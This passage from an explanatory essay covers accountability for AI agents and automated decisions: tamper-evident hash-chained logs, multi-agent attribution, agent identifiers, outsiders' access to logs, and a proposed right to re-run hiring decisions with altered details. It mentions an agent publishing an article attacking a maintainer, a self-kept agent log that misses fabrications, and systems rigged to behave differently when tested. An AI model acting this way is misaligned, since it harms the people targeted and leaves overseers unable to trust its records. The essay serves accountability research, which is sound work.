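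The operator in Shambaugh's case could make the denial checkable in the same way, for example by stating that no message to the agent mentioned Shambaugh after he closed the request and before the article appeared. The operator's copy of the messages could not prove this. The model companies' copies might, but only if Shambaugh knew every company involved and got records from all of them.

### What a hash chain can catch

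Engineers often protect a log with a hash chain, which makes it tamper-evident. A hash function turns any text into a short code, here called a fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

where H is the hash function. Here is an invented log with three entries. The fingerprints are shortened to four characters, whereas Aegis uses a function whose fingerprints are usually written with 64.

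| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00, operator writes "Publish a reply to him" | none | 7c1a |
| 2 | 14:03, agent drafts an article | 7c1a | e940 |
| 3 | 14:05, agent publishes the article | e940 | 25bf |

If the operator later changes the first entry to "Do not reply to him", its fingerprint becomes, say, 91d3, but the second entry still contains 7c1a. Anyone who recomputes the fingerprints will notice the mismatch.

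An operator who controls the whole log can get around this by recomputing the second and third fingerprints as well, which makes the forged chain consistent. The operator can also delete entries from the end. If the third entry is removed, the first two still match, and nothing in them shows that the agent published anything. A digital signature doesn't prevent either if the operator holds the signing key.

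Both tricks fail if someone outside has a copy of the latest fingerprint, 25bf, because neither altered log ends with it. An operator who sent the latest fingerprint to an outside organisation every hour could rewrite at most the last hour of the log without being noticed. The fingerprints would not reveal any private messages to that organisation.

An outside copy doesn't help with events that were never logged. If the operator gave the order by editing SOUL.md, and the program doesn't log edits to that file, the chain starts with the draft and passes every check. The chain also preserves entries that were false from the start, such as an approval nobody gave. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. A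 second log kept by someone else may therefore help a claimant more than stronger protection for the first.

Some developers also log the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. This reasoning can provide useful leads, but it may leave out whatever actually influenced the action. For example, the agent Rathbun wrote in one comment that its operator had told it to stop arguing with software maintainers, but also that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to rely on. The instructions an agent received and the actions it took are stronger evidence than its own account of why it acted.

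### Several agents and several companies

Agents can pass work to other agents, which makes it harder to establish who caused what. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent delegates a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on that requests sensitive data from an outside service. The log contains the second agent's request but not the first agent's part in it. Aegis has the same weakness, since it records which agent made a request but not everyone who passed the task along.

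Small gaps add up along such a chain. If a task passes through four handovers, and each has an independent 90% chance of being in somebody's log, the chance of recovering the whole chain is

0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

Srinivasan (2026) writes that interactions between AI agents are typically not logged and are difficult to reconstruct. IST's workshop report *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* attributes this partly to current logging practices, which assume an identifiable human behind each action.

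Shared formats would make it easier to combine different companies' logs. Srinivasan points to OpenTelemetry, which has published common conventions for recording agents' actions and their use of tools. But a shared format doesn't determine what companies must record. Zhao examined a draft internet standard for agent identity and found that its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. Those details matter most to an outsider, because if the log records only "send email", a company may be unable to find the entry about the person who complains.

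Current guidance usually divides responsibility for logging by role. The agent's developer builds logging that captures inputs, tool use, outputs and reasoning, and a display where users can check what the agent did for them. The deployer adapts the logging to its own use, protects the logs and monitors them. Whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents keeps their records consistent across companies. This division makes sense for a bank that buys an agent from a software company, but it offers little to Shambaugh, who was not a user and whose deployer was an anonymous individual running free software.

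Agent identifiers could make it harder for AI agents to act anonymously. AI Frontiers proposes tying each agent's actions to a registered record of its identity and of the person or company it acts for, so that investigators can reach someone who is legally responsible. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agent identity a research priority in February 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests to websites so that the sites can verify where the requests come from.

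These identifiers prove different things. A signature from ChatGPT's agent lets a website confirm which company's product visited, but not necessarily which customer sent it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes decentralised identifiers, which let an agent prove its identity without a central registry. Such an identifier could show that the same agent wrote two articles, but Shambaugh could trace the operator through it only if somebody kept a record linking it to a real name.

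Making that name public would harm people who have good reasons to use a pseudonym, as many programmers do. The registry could keep it sealed until a court or an authority orders disclosure. A harder problem is that someone who plans to harass people won't register an agent. Websites would have to restrict agents without an identifier, but an agent can pretend to be a human. Shambaugh has called for rules on identification and operator liability that platforms would have to enforce.

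If the logs are missing, the text may still contain clues about which agent wrote it. Nian and colleagues tested a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's writing, which an auditor with the right key can detect later. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' names from the text, the reported attribution rate was about 21% to 24%. Even perfect attribution would not show who had told the agent to write a passage.

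### Who outside may ask for the record

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers, and recorded which safeguards each described clearly.

| Safeguard | Documents that clearly describe it |
|---|---|
| Traces of what the agent did | 37 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 |
| A check by something independent of the agent | 4 |
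| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge the action | 1 |

Only one document included a clear way to challenge an action, and it was about AI design in general. The sample was not random, only one person did the main coding, and companies may have complaint procedures that they don't describe in such documents. The imbalance is still striking, because 30 of the documents contained a clear acknowledgement that agents can affect people other than their users.

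Shi and DiFranzo argue that outsiders lack notice that an agent acted, standing (a recognised right to challenge what it did), and an identifier with which to find the action in the company's records. A traveller whose booking an agent cancelled for somebody else can't ask for the right log entry if she doesn't know it exists. They propose showing her the action that involved her, the authority the agent claimed for it, the responsible organisation and a way to get the action corrected.

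She would not see the rest of the log. They also warn against logging everything, because a full trace can contain employees' work, users' private messages and data about other people. Keeping all of it as evidence can conflict with privacy, as happened with the ChatGPT logs. They recommend that companies collect only what a dispute would require, give each role its own limited view, and delete records after a fixed time unless a dispute begins.

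A limited view protects privacy but leaves the company to decide what the traveller sees. That view may be enough to get a booking restored, but to prove in court that an employee told the agent to cancel it, she would need the underlying entries. One remedy would be to combine the limited view with a hash chain by including the latest fingerprint of the log in the cancellation notice, which would make the traveller the outside holder. She could not read the log, but if a court later ordered the company to produce it, she could check whether anyone had rewritten the entries covered by the fingerprint. The automatic confirmation from Tesla's servers similarly helped show that the company had received the crash data.

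A right to see an agent's logs also needs a definition of who counts as affected. The recipient of an email, the owner of a changed booking and the subject of an article are clear cases. Giving the right to everyone named in a log would go too far, because a company could use it to find out which competitors' agents had been researching it. Limiting the right to actions that changed something for the person, or published something about them, would avoid most of this. The logging duties in the EU's AI Act cover only high-risk systems and give the people affected no access to the logs.

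None of this works if nobody can find the operator, so the websites where agents act may be the best place to start. Shambaugh had to ask GitHub, as a favour, not to delete the agent's account. A rule could require websites to preserve an account's posts and sign-up details after a plausible complaint, and to disclose the sign-up details if a court orders it. This would preserve the public part of the record and perhaps help identify the operator, but it would not preserve the messages on the operator's machine.

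## A proposed right to re-run the decision with changed details

A rejected applicant may get an explanation or a copy of her data, but she can't test a different answer on the system that rejected her. In March 2026 Stewart proposed letting her submit altered versions of her application to the version of the system that judged her and see whether the result changes. He supports the proposal with a study of 168 cases, in which people with access to evidence nearly always succeeded. The study can't show that access caused their success, and a re-run can mislead if scores also change by chance.

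### How the re-run would work

The right would apply when an algorithm played a material part in a decision against someone. That person would have 30 days to ask for access and could submit up to 50 queries. A test copy of the system would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank, without revealing the model's internals or training data. The person would not need a lawyer or a lawsuit. For important decisions such as hiring and credit, the organisation would also test a standard set of changes chosen by a regulator, such as a different name or date format.

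Any of four results would give her grounds for appeal:

1. a change reverses the outcome, for example from reject to accept;
2. a change moves her by more than 15 percentile points;
3. she is within 10 percentile points of the pass mark, and a change moves her by more than 5;
4. at least three changes fit a known pattern of discrimination, such as lower scores for terms that suggest age.

The organisation would then have to justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. It would have to keep logs for three years, and if it no longer had the version of the system used in her case, there would be a presumption in her favour. Saying that a human made the decision would not be a sufficient defence. Stewart argues that if the score influenced the human, the organisation has to explain the score, and if it had no influence, it is unclear why the organisation uses the system.

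His example is Maria, a 58-year-old who applies for a senior engineering job. The screening tool scores her 0.42, below the threshold of 0.60. She tries four changes, one at a time.

| Change | New score |
|---|---|
| Graduation year from 1991 to 2011 | 0.71 |
| "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" | 0.58 |
| "25 years enterprise" to "extensive full-stack" | 0.64 |
| "J2EE, SOAP" to "Spring Boot, REST" | 0.69 |

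The changed graduation year is her best evidence, because it suggests that she is 20 years younger and takes her over the threshold. But the altered CV is odd, since it describes somebody who graduated in 2011 and has 25 years of experience. The new name changes her apparent sex and ethnicity together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The last change replaces older programming technologies with newer ones, which an employer may have a good reason to prefer.

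*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes that the organisation tell people which change would have altered the result. The organisation can leave out an awkward factor, as in the Dun & Bradstreet example. Under Stewart's more recent proposal, Maria chooses which details to change.

### The study of 168 cases

Stewart collected lawsuits, regulatory actions and other formal challenges from 2012 to 2025. He coded access as full if the claimants obtained the inputs, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. He coded it as partial if they had only outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data. He counted a challenge as successful if it led to a settlement of at least $50,000, a judgment, an injunction or a formal regulatory finding.

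| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Claimants with some access succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases (93%), and those without it in 1 of 11 (9%). All six cases that failed despite full access concerned online platforms, which US law largely shields from liability for what users post. The quality of the explanation made little difference. All four claimants who received detailed explanations but no access lost.

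The paper's figures don't quite agree. A table that sorts the resolved cases by quality of explanation has 101 successes in 108 cases with access and 1 in 13 without. Counting the entries in the paper's case list gives 94 in 101 and 1 in 14. The text describes cases against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn as failures despite access, but the list codes all three as having no access. The text also describes a Belgian ruling on Deliveroo riders as a failure, while the list appears to count it as a success. The gap between the groups stays about the same size in every version, though a few recoded cases matter when the group without access has only 13 or 14 cases.

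Stewart says himself that the study can't establish cause and effect. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and claimants may drop a case if the evidence reveals nothing wrong. Defendants often settle when discovery would embarrass them, and judges may order more disclosure in cases that already look strong. Such selection can produce a large gap on its own. Suppose that access has no effect at all, that 90 of 100 strong claims get access and 10 of 100 weak ones do, and that strong claims succeed 90% of the time and weak ones 10%. The success rates are then

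with access: (90 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.1) / 100 = 82%

without access: (10 × 0.9 + 90 × 0.1) / 100 = 18%

The coding makes the problem worse. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim, such as that the system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they couldn't. But people who can make a specific claim probably had a stronger case to begin with. Sometimes he counted access itself as a success, as with the New Jersey order to disclose TrueAllele's source code, which he coded as full access. He also selected federal enforcement actions that had produced consent decrees, settlements over $50,000 or formal findings, which is nearly his definition of success. This rule leaves out investigations that came to nothing, and because agencies can usually compel evidence, it mostly adds successes with access.

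He coded every case alone. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, his judgement about access changed in three. Some of the outcomes are also debatable. He counts the Apple Card investigation as a success because the bank changed its policy, although the regulator found no unlawful discrimination.

Several of the cases without access failed for reasons that had little to do with evidence. According to the list, three drivers' cases against Uber and Lyft failed because of arbitration, and two complaints failed because the Federal Trade Commission took no action. Maria's 50 queries would not have solved either problem. Stewart's better argument is that it is unfair for people to lose because they never get to see the evidence, as they can now, rather than because the evidence is against them.

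### What an organisation would have to keep

For a simple scoring formula, an organisation needs to keep the formula, the applicant's data and the threshold. For a language model that reads CVs, it needs to keep much more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the exact versions of the model and its tokenizer (the program that splits text into the pieces a model reads), the software and hardware, the settings, the exact requests and the scoring rules. It also recommends storing hashes of the files, which are digital fingerprints like those that protect an AI agent's log. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, gives a similar list of what an exact re-run requires but warns that the output may still differ.

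To test Maria's altered CV, the employer needs a working copy of the old model as well as its stored answers. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that can replay an agent's whole run from recorded answers, but it needs a new answer from the model once somebody edits the prompt, and altering the CV edits the prompt.

Many organisations use a model on another company's servers and can't keep a copy. A later paper on the same recorder, also called *NovaFabric* (2026), notes that hosted models drift, so repeating a prompt a month later is "a new experiment". Under Stewart's presumption, an employer could lose an appeal because its supplier had retired a model. This would give employers a strong reason to demand contracts that require suppliers to keep old models, as Stewart intends, but a small employer may have little bargaining power. He estimates the cost of testing at a single-digit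 percentage of the cost of deployment, based on what companies spend on credit disputes and data requests. That spending is a poor guide to the cost of keeping an old language model running.

The re-run may also need other people's data. A percentile rank requires the other applicants' scores, and a tool that compares CVs directly requires the CVs themselves, in the same order. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested how four language models chose between a stronger and a weaker CV. All four picked the stronger one more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. If an employer re-ran Maria's application in a different position, that change alone could alter the result. Keeping everybody's CVs to prevent this would add to the privacy problem that the ChatGPT logs raised.

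### When the same application gets different scores

A language model normally chooses its words with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable word, so the same CV should always get the same score. In practice it may not. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions matters:

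(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Maria's score could therefore depend on how many other people were using the model at the time.

Engineers can prevent this. The company wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that it produced identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but the server handled about 61.5% less work. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead that guarantees repeatable outputs only for requests that need them, such as safety audits. In hiring, an employer would have to use this method for the original decision too. If the employer used it only for re-runs, the re-runs would agree with each other but might not reproduce the score that led to the rejection.

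Where scores still vary, repeated runs help. If s is the standard deviation of the score from run to run, and the employer runs each version of the CV n times, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of

s × √(2/n)

Suppose s is 0.10. With one run of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.14, so the 0.16 that Maria gained by changing her name could easily be chance. With ten runs of each, the standard error falls to about 0.045, and the same gain is more than three standard errors. But those runs would use 20 of her 50 queries, so repeated runs shouldn't count towards the limit. She should also start by submitting her real application unchanged. If it averages 0.61 over many runs, her rejection was bad luck, and she has a good argument without changing any details.

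Repeated runs don't remove a model's sensitivity to wording and layout. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote several versions of CVs for 102 invented candidates without changing their qualifications. Six small open models scored each CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores in pairs. Rewriting the CVs changed the result of 28% to 46% of the comparisons, depending on the model. Larger commercial models may be less sensitive. But Maria still needs to test some changes that shouldn't affect her score, because if adding a redundant summary moves it as much as changing her graduation year does, the effect may not be specific to the year.

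Stewart expects harmless variations to move an applicant by 2 to 5 percentile points, based on informal tests that he admits nobody has validated. His threshold of 5 points for people near the pass mark leaves almost no margin above that. He also estimates that 8% of changes would move an applicant by more than 20 points, and 40% by more than 10. Even at 8%, if the results were independent, the share of applicants who got at least one such result from a standard set of 15 changes would be

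1 − 0.92¹⁵ ≈ 71%

His actual threshold is 15 points, so the share would be even higher. Most rejected applicants could then appeal, and adjudicators would need to see every result, including the changes that made no difference.

### What a changed score proves

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, turns a similar test into a tool for auditors. It scores a person, replaces the details that reveal protected characteristics with those of the favoured group, and scores the person again:

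shift = original score − score with the favoured group's details

For Maria's graduation year, the shift is 0.42 − 0.71 = −0.29. Barach tested the method on census data, with a high income standing in for a successful application. Reviewing 5% of the decisions found 55% of the people harmed, meaning those whose rejections would have been reversed by the altered details. A review that selected people by group found 6%. The test does not show how many of these rejections were unlawful.

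If changing only "woman" to "man" reverses the decision, that is strong evidence of direct discrimination. A reversal after changing the graduation year is harder to interpret because the year indicates both age and how recent someone's training is. Under US law, the employer could argue that recent training is a reasonable factor other than age. Stewart leaves this question to the adjudicator.

A large shift can also be peculiar to one CV. Roy and colleagues gave each CV 80 Indian names and found no significant link between scores and surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution protects. Yet one model scored the same version of a surgeon's CV at 30 under the name Rahul Damor, from the protected group, and at 70 under Rahul Tiwari. Other differences favoured the protected group. A real Rahul Damor could show that his name had lowered his score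 by 40 points. That is a serious complaint about an arbitrary tool, but he would need group statistics like those at issue in *Mobley* to show that the tool put his group at a disadvantage.

Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to have limited "what-if" access to a model, and think the GDPR arguably provides for it already. They see it mainly as a way to correct false data. Changing a true fact proves less, because a strange result shows only that there is an error somewhere near the applicant's case. For example, Maria's 0.42 might be accurate and the 0.71 too generous to recent graduates. A small difference can also legitimately change a decision, as when a lender refuses a 17-year-old and accepts an 18-year-old.

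A score that doesn't change proves even less because, as Barach warns, the test misses any proxy that nobody thought to alter. If Maria changed only her graduation year, "J2EE" could still reveal her age. On the test data, correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between the groups but did not close it, because apparently neutral qualifications were also correlated with group membership.

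### How either side could cheat

An applicant might use her queries to learn what raises her score. Maria has learned that "Spring Boot, REST" is worth 0.27 points, and she could put those words in her next application whether or not she knows the technologies. Stewart argues that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possible inputs, far too few to reconstruct a complex model, but applicants don't need to reconstruct the model to learn which words raise their scores. A hundred applicants who shared their results would have 5,000 queries. Stewart proposes that organisations look for coordinated patterns and limit each person to 10 queries a month across all applications. That limit conflicts with his own proposal, since Maria would need five months to use her 50 queries and could not finish a standard set of 15 in one month.

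The damage would probably be modest in hiring, where an interviewer can check whether somebody knows Spring Boot. It would be much greater in fraud detection, because a fraudster could learn how to avoid suspicion. Stewart would let people test fraud detection systems only through licensed representatives and after a delay.

An organisation has more to gain from cheating. It knows which queries are tests and could program the system to ignore names and graduation years only during those tests. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud. He proposes unannounced checks with unusual changes, logs that show whether the system treats tests differently, and penalties if it does. A regulator could also compare the tested model's hash with the hash recorded when the decision was made.

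An employer could also weaken the test by using a tool that returns only "shortlist" or "reject", which would hide most changes in score. In one of Roy and colleagues' examples, removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's CV lowered a model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still recommended shortlisting the candidate every time. Stewart acknowledges that percentile thresholds don't suit a tool with only two outputs. An applicant would therefore have to reverse the outcome or show a consistent pattern.

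### Fair-housing testing as a precedent

Stewart's main precedent is paired testing, which civil rights groups and US agencies have used against housing discrimination for decades. Two testers who differ in race but are otherwise well matched ask about the same homes and record the answers. In the best-known case, *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman*, a company told a Black tester, Sylvia Coleman, that it had no vacancies and told a white tester, Kent Willis, that it had some, according to Quimbee's summary. The Equal Rights Center says the Supreme Court's 1982 decision established that testers can sue under the Fair Housing Act even though they don't intend to rent.

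The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) explains that paired tests suit trial courts because they supply specific facts about specific people. The Justice Department runs its own testing programme, and *Understanding the Federal Fair Housing Testing Program* (2023) describes how its tests supported a 1997 case against a landlord in New Jersey. Maria's results would suit courts for the same reason. They would also be easier to check than a paired test, because nobody can put Coleman's question to the same letting agent again under identical conditions.

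Landlords did adapt, although Stewart says that the gaming that critics predicted never happened in housing, which may be true of home seekers. Freiberg and Squires, in *Changing Contexts and New Directions for the Use of Testing*, report that many violators in the New York City region changed their practices to avoid detection. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) notes that overt discrimination had become less common since 1977 while subtler forms remained a concern.

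The landlords did this without knowing who the testers were. Under Stewart's proposal, the employer would know that every query was a test. The queries would also test only the software, while Coleman's visit tested how the company actually treated her. Regulators could make up for this by also secretly sending fictitious applications to the live system, as Kim and Eisler propose for testers. That takes many applications, while Maria's queries would be cheaper and would concern her own rejection.
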